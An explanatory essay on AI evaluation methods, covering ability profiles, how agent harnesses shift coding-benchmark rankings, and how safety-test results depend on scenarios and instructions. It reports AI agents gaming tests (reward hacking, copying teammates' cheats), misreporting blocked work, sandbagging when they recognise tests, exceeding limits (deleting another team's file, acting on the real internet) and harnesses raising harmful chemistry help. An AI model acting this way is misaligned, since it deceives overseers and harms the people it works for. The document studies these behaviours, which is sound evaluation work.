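Some evaluators report a profile of abilities instead of a single ranking. ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2025, grades each test question on 18 scales for how much it requires various abilities and kinds of knowledge. It then estimates the level on each scale at which a given model succeeds half the time. These 18 levels form the model's profile, which a user can compare with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

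A profile depends less on a test's difficulty than an average score does. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the base difficulty of the video game *Slay the Spire*, but only 17% at the hardest. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of questions at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. It would score 70% on a test split evenly between levels 2 and 3, and 30% on one split evenly between levels 3 and 4. The averages differ widely, but both tests place the agent's ability at level 3, where it succeeds half the time.

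A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses can also be more stable than its overall ranking. In Lee's breakdown of the Epoch index, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 overall but scored lower on software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. Its record score of 170 was in mathematics. Kan and colleagues later found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering on their own tasks, although it came first overall. Two evaluators using different tasks found a similar weakness in successive versions of the model. A user who mainly needs software can use this finding without deciding how much mathematics should count.

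Someone still has to choose the scales. If an ability has no scale, differences in that ability will show up as unexplained successes and failures, or evaluators will attribute them to another ability. A scale also has to order questions by difficulty in a way that holds for every agent. A scale based on human effort may not, for the same reason that METR's task lengths may not suit every machine. Evaluators can check this by plotting an agent's success rate against difficulty. If the rate doesn't fall as difficulty rises, the scale doesn't capture what that agent finds difficult.

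Profiles rank one of two agents above the other only if it reaches at least the other's level on every scale. The profiles of the two mail sorters from the first section would cross, with A higher on printed addresses and B higher on handwritten ones. The bank could use the profiles to predict how each machine would handle the bank's letters, including any more smudged than those in the test. To choose between the machines, the bank would still have to count how many of its letters are printed.

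## Coding agents and the software around the model

An agent's rank can also change when the tasks stay the same. Changing only the harness, the software around the model, can move a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. Harnesses affect safety scores too, but most of the evidence comes from programming benchmarks, where researchers have run the same models in several harnesses.

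### What a harness does

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from issues reported in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and a copy of the project's code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests.

The model only turns one text into another and keeps no information between calls, so at each step the harness writes a prompt that contains the instructions, the issue, a list of tools and some record of the work so far. It treats the model's reply as a final answer, a command to run or an error. If the reply is a command, the harness runs it and controls how much of the output is passed to the model. When the record gets too long, the harness deletes or summarises the older parts. It may also retry failed commands, check the code before submitting it, and stop the agent after a set number of steps.

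Suppose a model runs the tests and the only failure appears on line 3,000 of the output. If the harness shows just the first 2,000 lines, the model may submit a broken fix, however good it is at programming. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines whether and when the model gets feedback on them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a benchmark score should be attributed to the model and harness together.

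In an extreme case, the harness does so much that the choice of model hardly affects the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. On one task, seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical data. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, four still got everything right, one averaged 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model had scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for two leading models.

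### Large changes on the same tasks

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks they compared a harness built for that kind of task with a generalist harness that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 SWE-bench tasks, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers.

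The leaderboard has since added newer models. According to its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, that model solved 68% of the SWE-bench tasks in the specialised harness and 34% in the generalist one. Zhang and colleagues cite the same leaderboard for two other models whose scores were lower in the generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. The better results also cost more. Sonnet's run cost $506 in the specialised harness, or about $15 per solved task, and $128 in the generalist one, or about $7.50 per solved task.

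On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The six leading models in SEAL scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so the 9.5-point difference between harnesses was about twice the gap between the best and worst of those models. If another developer had reported 50% for its model in its own harness, nobody could have told from the published scores which model was better.

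### Why some harness effects reverse rankings

A harness can change scores greatly without changing the order of the models. To separate the two effects, we can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average score over all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average score over all models minus the overall average. The interaction is the rest of a score's difference from the overall average, such as the extra benefit one model gets from a particular harness. If every model runs in every harness, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the overall average) equals the sum of the variances of these three parts. Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks report such a split.

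When we compare two models in the same harness, the harness effect cancels out. If there is no interaction, the gap between them is the same in every harness and their order can't change. Two sets of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard illustrate this:

| Benchmark | Model | One harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34% (generalist) |
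| | GPT-5 | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 12% (generalist) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (CORE-Agent) | 42.2% (Claude Code) |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% (CORE-Agent) | 62.2% (Claude Code) |

On SWE-bench, both models score 34 points lower in the generalist harness, so Sonnet leads by 22 points in both harnesses. In squared percentage points, the model variance is 121, the harness variance is 289 and the interaction is zero. On CORE-Bench, Sonnet gains 24 points from the switch and Opus loses 9, which reverses their ranking. The interaction there is 69.4, much larger than the model variance of 2.8 or the harness variance of 15.1. The CORE-Bench results for Claude Code come from the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*.

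With two models and two harnesses, the models' order reverses between harnesses exactly when the interaction variance exceeds the model variance, regardless of the harness variance. The largest falls on the leaderboard are therefore poor evidence that rankings are unreliable. The less striking CORE-Bench results are much better evidence, although the benchmark has only 45 tasks. Opus led by 23 to 17 in one harness, and Sonnet led by 28 to 19 in the other.

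Kapoor and colleagues also found that the better harness can depend on the model family. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

### A controlled experiment

Different teams built most of these harnesses and put different amounts of effort into them, so leaderboards don't show which features matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with three harnesses of their own. They chose the models GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were nearly equal. Each model attempted the same 100 SWE-bench tasks twice in each harness, with at most 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step.

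The minimal harness gave the model the full record of earlier steps and long descriptions of every tool, and did not retry failed commands. The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved the five most relevant ones, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after temporary failures. The full harness added checks after each step, looked for repeated actions and contradictions, and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

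| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

A different model ranks first in each column. Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were at most 5 points apart. The variance between harnesses, averaged over the models, was 18.48, or 7.8 times the variance between models averaged over the harnesses (2.37).

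Both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Separating it out gives variances of 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. The interaction is less than a tenth of the total but three times the model variance, which is why the order of the models changed so often. There are nine ways to pick two models and two harnesses from the table, and in six of them, which model scores higher depends on the harness.

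Records of the runs suggest how the harnesses helped. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that hadn't tested anything. Zhang and colleagues expect such checks to help most with models that are often wrongly confident, which would produce an interaction between model and harness.

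The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts, and in one of the two runs the models were tied. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

The ratio of 7.8 also depends on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues compared. They picked models of similar ability and deliberately chose very different harnesses. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. They don't claim that 7.8 is typical, and they restrict their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability. They also acknowledge that the harness variance depends on which harnesses an evaluator samples, and that there is no standard way to sample them. An evaluator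 who wants to know how much harnesses matter in general therefore has to decide how much weight to give each harness, much as a test designer does with environments.

### More models and more harnesses

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 tasks, such as updating records, repairing software and preparing reports. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5 to 9.5 points. No harness was best for every model, and some models' ranks changed a lot between harnesses. Kimi-K3 ranked ninth in Claude Code, with a score of 60.0, and tied for third in OpenCode, with 69.5.

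The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues traced part of this gap to Qwen's frequent attempts to open files with a tool called "read", which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. The missing tool barely affected the other models, which opened text files in Goose with ordinary shell commands.

Splitting the variance of the eight models that Yao and colleagues ran through paid services in the same way as before gives 1.9 for the model, 1.7 for the harness and 2.6 for the interaction, so the interaction is again larger than the model variance. But Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the interaction figure includes chance variation between runs. If we add the two models they ran on their own machines, which were mostly weaker, the model variance rises to 27 and becomes the largest part.

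Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem will not disappear as models improve, partly because Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them as its own models got better. The evidence from Harness-Bench is mixed. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, still met every requirement on anywhere from 23% to 32% of tasks, depending on the harness.

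*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GLM-5.3 in nine harnesses that had the same tools, step limits and time limits. On τ-bench, where the agent handles requests from a shop's customers, Sol's score ranged from 35% to 85% and GLM's from 16% to 63%. Yet Sol beat GLM in every harness on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, GDPval, GLM led in three of the nine harnesses, but it won at most about 52% of direct comparisons.

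So even very large harness effects rarely reversed the order of two models this far apart when both ran in the same harness. Comparing them across harnesses could still put them in the wrong order. On τ-bench, GLM in its best harness scored higher than Sol did in three of the others.

Sol refused to attempt eight network-security tasks on Terminal-Bench, and Wang and colleagues removed those tasks for both models. Sol averaged 68.3% on the remaining 81 tasks, but would have averaged 62.2% if the refusals had counted as failures. Removing the tasks is reasonable for measuring skill, but an employer who needs network-security work would want to count the refusals.

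Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran a smaller study of τ-bench in which three models attempted 15 tasks in each of the benchmark's four harnesses. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. GPT-4o tied for first in one harness and came last in another. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was first or joint first in all four, and the only two models that changed places were never more than one task apart. When the researchers repeated one of Sonnet's runs without changing anything, its score rose by two tasks, so they present the results as rough estimates.

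### Stable rankings of complete agents

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* seems to suggest the opposite. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, and finds that agents' rankings stay predictable when the harness changes, but their scores do not. In one test, the researchers selected tasks using results from all harnesses except one, then used those tasks to predict full benchmark results for agents in the remaining harness. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Score predictions were much less accurate, and on Online Mind2Web they were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

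The results don't conflict, because the study ranks complete agents. A model in one harness and the same model in another are separate entries. The four CORE-Bench agents in the earlier table, for example, rank as follows:

1. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code
2. Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent
3. Opus 4.1 in Claude Code
4. Sonnet 4.5 in CORE-Agent

A shorter version of CORE-Bench could reproduce this order perfectly, and Opus would still be ahead in one harness and behind in the other.

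The study also argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order. This is true when a harness raises or lowers every model's score in the same way, as on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but not when models respond differently to the same harness. As with correlations between benchmarks, a stable order among many agents (101 on Terminal-Bench) is weak evidence of which of two leading models is better.

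A buyer choosing between complete agents can therefore rely on a well-chosen short test. A developer choosing a model for its own harness needs results from that harness, or at least evidence that the models rank in the same order in several others.

### Choosing a harness for a fair comparison

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same harness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) does this with a small program called mini-SWE-agent. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so first and third place were four tasks apart. Vals AI has since archived the results.

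Locking the harness makes it clear what differs between the entries, but it favours models that suit the chosen harness. A tester who locked Harness-Bench to Claude Code would put Qwen3.8-27B above Kimi-K3, and one who chose OpenCode would put Kimi-K3 ahead. Without a lock, a difference between harnesses can look like a difference between models. In Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B both score 86.8% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, but Opus scores 83.4% in OpenCode. A reader who saw only that score next to Qwen's 86.8% would think Qwen was better.

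Another approach is to let each developer use its best harness. This measures what customers can buy, and it doesn't penalise a model for lacking a tool that its developer would normally supply. ARC Prize moved in this direction when it allowed developers' own memory features. But this approach favours companies that can spend more on harness engineering, and it is hard to tell from the results how well the model would perform on its own.

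A developer's own harness also isn't always the best for its models. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, none of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models did best in Codex, OpenAI's harness. One of them, Sol, did better in five of the other six harnesses than in Codex.

Searching for a model's best harness inflates its score. Suppose seven harnesses are equally good for a model, and chance typically moves each score by one point. The highest of the seven scores will be about 1.35 points too high on average, giving the model an advantage over any competitor tested with only one harness. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, picking a separate harness for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points compared with one shared harness. Average scores changed by no more than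 0.14 points, so a harness that appears best for a model may not remain so on new tasks.

A full grid runs every model in every harness. Only a grid can measure the interaction between model and harness, and two of each are enough for a first check. Zhang and colleagues' grid of 1,800 attempts cost $216, but the cost rises quickly with more expensive models and longer tasks, and Harness-Bench used 20,454 attempts.

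A grid of results doesn't settle which model is best when the models' order changes between harnesses. In the earlier example, if the weight is split between CORE-Agent and Claude Code, Opus 4.1 leads only when CORE-Agent gets more than 60% of it. Equal weights would put Sonnet 4.5 first, but an evaluator would still have to justify them. Averaging over harnesses favours models that work acceptably in every harness. That suits a company whose customers will run its model in unknown harnesses, but a programmer who can choose another harness has no reason to care how Qwen performs in Goose.

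Zhang and colleagues accept either a locked harness or a grid for comparing models. At a minimum, they want every published score to come with a description of the harness, including its tools, its limits, and how it handles memory, errors and checking. This would at least show readers which scores they can't compare.

An agent may score higher than another only because it used more resources. Giving all agents the same limit addresses this, but the choice of which resource to limit favours some designs. When run in Goose, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash had similar average scores on Harness-Bench (71.5 and 69.9). Flash used about five times as many tokens per task but cost about a fifth as much (6 cents against 27). A tight limit on tokens would therefore hurt Flash, and a tight limit on cost would hurt Sol. A limit on steps would favour agents that do more in each step.

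Costs also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. They found Claude Opus 4.1 among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. The leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* calculates costs without the discounts that providers give for text a model has recently processed, which makes harnesses that resend the same material look more expensive than they are.

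Time limits favor agents that run on fast servers as well as agents that work efficiently. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their timings may be unrepresentative, because they ran many attempts at once and sometimes hit the providers' usage limits.

An evaluator can avoid picking a single limit by plotting accuracy against cost. An agent that is both cheaper and more accurate than another is better at any budget. On average, fewer than a third of the models that Kapoor and colleagues tested gave the best accuracy available for their cost. To choose among these, a buyer still has to decide how much an extra solved task is worth.

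## Safety tests and the choice of scenarios

Coding benchmarks measure what an agent can do when it tries. A safety test usually estimates how often an agent does something harmful in scenarios the testers have written, such as a request for help with a poison or a task that is easy to cheat on. The score is still a weighted sum over environments, so choosing different scenarios can change the ranking. The score also depends on whether the agent is able to do the harm, and on how heavily the testers penalise it for refusing or failing to do useful work.

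### Why an incapable agent can look safest

Suppose testers send two agents 100 harmful requests each. The skilled agent attempts 10 of them and succeeds at 9. The clumsy agent attempts 60 and succeeds at 3. If the testers count only the harm done, the clumsy agent looks three times as safe, although it was willing to attempt six times as many requests. At the skilled agent's 90% success rate, it would have completed 54 of them.

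The clumsy agent's score accurately reflects how much harm it would do today, but is misleading as a measure of what the agent is inclined to do, or of how much harm it would do if someone later gave it better tools.

If the test also includes 100 ordinary requests, the skilled agent completes 90 of them and the clumsy one completes 5. A third agent refuses everything. If c is the penalty for one uncompleted ordinary request, as a fraction of the penalty for one harmful act, the total penalties are 9 + 10c for the skilled agent, 3 + 95c for the clumsy one and 100c for the third. The third agent ranks first if c is below 0.1, and the skilled agent does if c is higher. With 1,000 ordinary requests and the same success rates, the threshold drops to 0.01.

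In *Every Model Cheats*, a test of 22 language models by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave each model 23 hacking puzzles and checked whether it looked up the answer or searched the testing system for it. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never tried to cheat, but it solved at most one puzzle under any of the three sets of instructions. In one condition, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages. The researchers discarded that run because counting it would have credited Grok with good behaviour when it had barely acted.

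Kouremetis and colleagues counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, which removes part of the effect of ability. Weak models can still do badly on this measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 52% of the puzzles when nobody told it not to, and solved only two without cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend between cheating and capability.

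In other safety tests, ability may make an agent look safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites research that found strong correlations between safety scores and general capability. A test of truthfulness, for instance, partly rewards knowing the facts. Testers therefore can't apply the same correction for ability to every safety test.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this.

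| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders can't check whether the scenarios suit some models better than others. According to Faisal, there are 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. The final score is a plain average over the scenarios, which means environments with more scenarios count for more.

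The average cheating rates show that dropping any 12 of the 25 scenarios could not reverse the order of Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 25 × 0.8 = 20 percentage points, and Flash's add up to 1,570. Astra's average on the remaining 13 could therefore be at most 20/13, or about 1.5%. The dropped scenarios could account for at most 1,200 of Flash's points, so its average could be no lower than (1,570 − 1,200)/13, or about 28%.

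The rankings in the middle of the table are less secure. If Gemini 4 Neon always cheated in one scenario where Fable 5.2 never did, dropping that scenario would leave Neon at 4.2% and Fable at 4.3%. Chance also affects the scores. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and its upper end is just below Neon's score.

This arithmetic covers only the scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and another team might have found situations in which Astra cheats often. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own safety audits, where a model may fail less often partly because the researchers never found the setup most likely to make it fail. In a report on tests that it and OpenAI had run on each other's models, Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (quoted in VentureBeat). Exchanging models at least keeps a developer's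 own blind spots from determining its score.

Most of the tasks in Gray Swan's test are ordinary office or software work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument for using them, that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes situations. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic's research, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This is a good reason to worry about a model that cheats in half its runs, but a much weaker reason to expect Neon to do more serious harm than Fable.

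Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Whether other safety tests give the same order

Some safety tests rank models in the same order. Gray Swan also measures how often attackers can get help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the three models below on both tests, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, the same order as on the cheating test.

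| Model | Cheating | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank differently on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Claude models just behind. On the cheating test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might therefore choose a different model than a company whose agent works unsupervised on internal files.

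A developer's own tests can also give conflicting results about which of two versions of a model is safer. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, the newer model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under its own heading, "Blocker Deception". To call one version safer, an evaluator would have to decide how many improper actions are as bad as one unreported obstacle.

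Government testers have also compared models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI examined five from leading developers. These were older than the models at the top of Gray Swan's table, so the results neither confirm nor contradict its ranking. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Kouremetis and colleagues, by contrast, counted searching for a published solution as cheating even when no rule forbade it.

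Such differences can greatly change the reported rates. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in about 0.3% of its records from Cybench, the benchmark that supplied the 23 hacking puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues found attempts to cheat on 33% of tasks, but they counted failed attempts and more kinds of cheating, and the models in the condition that produced this figure received no warning against it. NIST cautions that its figures describe what its current tool detected, and that different benchmarks may include different sets of models. If a table combined rates from both studies, its ranking of the models would reflect the testers' methods as much as the models' behavior.

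### Changing the instructions, the company or the harness

Kouremetis and colleagues held the puzzles and the harness fixed and varied only the instructions. One version had no rule about cheating, the standard version told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows how often five of the 22 models tried to cheat.

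| Model | No rule | Standard rule | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a rule, Opus cheated five times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the severe warning, Opus didn't cheat at all, while Gemini's rate stayed the same. Each model tried each puzzle once per condition, so the gap was 12 puzzles without a rule and only 3 with the warning. The evidence that Opus does worse than Gemini without a rule is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does better with the warning.

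Which version is fairer depends on what the test is for. The version with no rule partly measures whether a model guesses what the testers would object to, while the severe version measures whether it obeys a clear order. An employer who always gives detailed instructions can reasonably rely on the severe version, but one who expects an agent to respect unwritten rules will find the version with no rule more useful.

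Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all the records in this study for signs of cheating. It was also one of the 22 systems tested, and its overall cheating rate was the second lowest. Any bias in its judgments probably had little effect, because a pattern-matching program also scanned every record and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

An agent's teammates can affect its behavior as much as its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record to copy from, compared with 32%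 of those that had seen an empty record.

A model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat often in a team. A test in which 94% of agents cheat also can show little difference between models, even if they would differ widely when working alone.

Changing the harness can make a model help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five harnesses designed for scientific work and sent them 50 harmful chemistry requests. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with 2% of the requests. The rate rose to 72% in a harness called DrugAgent but stayed at 2% in one called STELLA. The researchers don't yet know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes.

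In a harder version of the test, an automated attacker reworded each request in response to the model's earlier answers. The harness then changed the order of the models:

| Model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 66% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 24% | 26% | 8% |

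GPT-5.2 was by far the least safe model without a harness, yet in CACTUS it was safer than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.5 was safer than GPT-5.6 Luna without a harness and in CACTUS, but less safe in the other four harnesses. Lee and colleagues ran this attack only once and used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, so small gaps in the table mean little. But GPT-5.5's rise from 2% to 60%, a difference of 29 requests out of 50, is unlikely to be due to chance.

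Averages over several models can hide such changes. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question between several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The gap between these two models therefore changed by 35.6 points, nearly the whole range of the six models' scores without a harness (11% to 49%).

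One cause was that map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that models scored 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy test when they answered the same questions in their own words than when they chose from listed options. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the higher score may not mean that the models behaved more safely. Detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge would also have made four of five exploratory findings spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

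Gringras also asked whether a single score combining the four benchmarks would reliably measure a model's safety. The estimated reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Given this uncertainty, a developer would have little basis for using the combined score to decide whether to release a model.

### Models that recognise or train for a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose two agents would each cheat on 20% of real tasks. One recognises 90% of tests and never cheats on those, while the other recognises none. The first would then cheat on 2% of tests and the second on 20%. Most safety tests can't detect this gap between test and real behaviour because they observe only what an agent does in the test, unlike environments that simulate what it would do elsewhere.

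This problem particularly affects the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Nothing shows that Astra cheated less because it recognized the test, but the low rate alone can't rule that out. Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being in a test, and acknowledges that this precaution is far from sufficient.

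A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities can distort the result in a different way, by failing on purpose and so appearing harmless. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

A model might also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an agent took real actions on the internet during a test by AISI, and that the researchers could not tell how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Testers therefore can't assume that every score is too favourable and correct them all in the same direction.

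Tests that rely on a model's written reasoning also cannot be applied in the same way to models that write their reasoning down and models that reason without writing.

Developers can also train a model on scenarios like those in a test. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training on cases like the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas carried over better. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting.

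Two models with the same score could behave very differently outside the test, depending on how their developers trained them. Keeping the test scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, stops developers from training on them, but developers can still write and train on similar ones, especially once the tester has published examples. A separate audit by people who didn't design the original test is a better check.

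### When to use a worst-case standard

An average score is useful to a company choosing an agent for routine work, where mistakes do limited harm and the company knows roughly which situations will arise. It is much less useful when one failure could be catastrophic or an attacker can choose the situation.

Suppose one agent does harm in 5% of runs in each of 25 scenarios, while another always does harm in one scenario and never in the rest. The second has the lower average failure rate, 4% against 5%, but an attacker who finds the bad scenario will succeed every time. If the standard is a failure rate of at most 10% in every scenario, only the first agent passes, and the evaluators don't have to decide how much weight each scenario deserves.

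Repeated attacks also make averages less informative. Towards AI describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with 44 scenarios, in which success rates for four kinds of attack ranged from 7.0% to 17.1%, but nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and over 99.9% in 100. An agent with a 17% rate is clearly worse than one with a 7% rate against a single attempt, but the two are practically the same against 100.

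Tests of dangerous abilities can approximate the worst case by removing an agent's protections. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore a very capable attacker, although it had cheated least in Gray Swan's test. The results are compatible because Gray Swan tested what the model tends to do, while AISI tested what it could do without safeguards.

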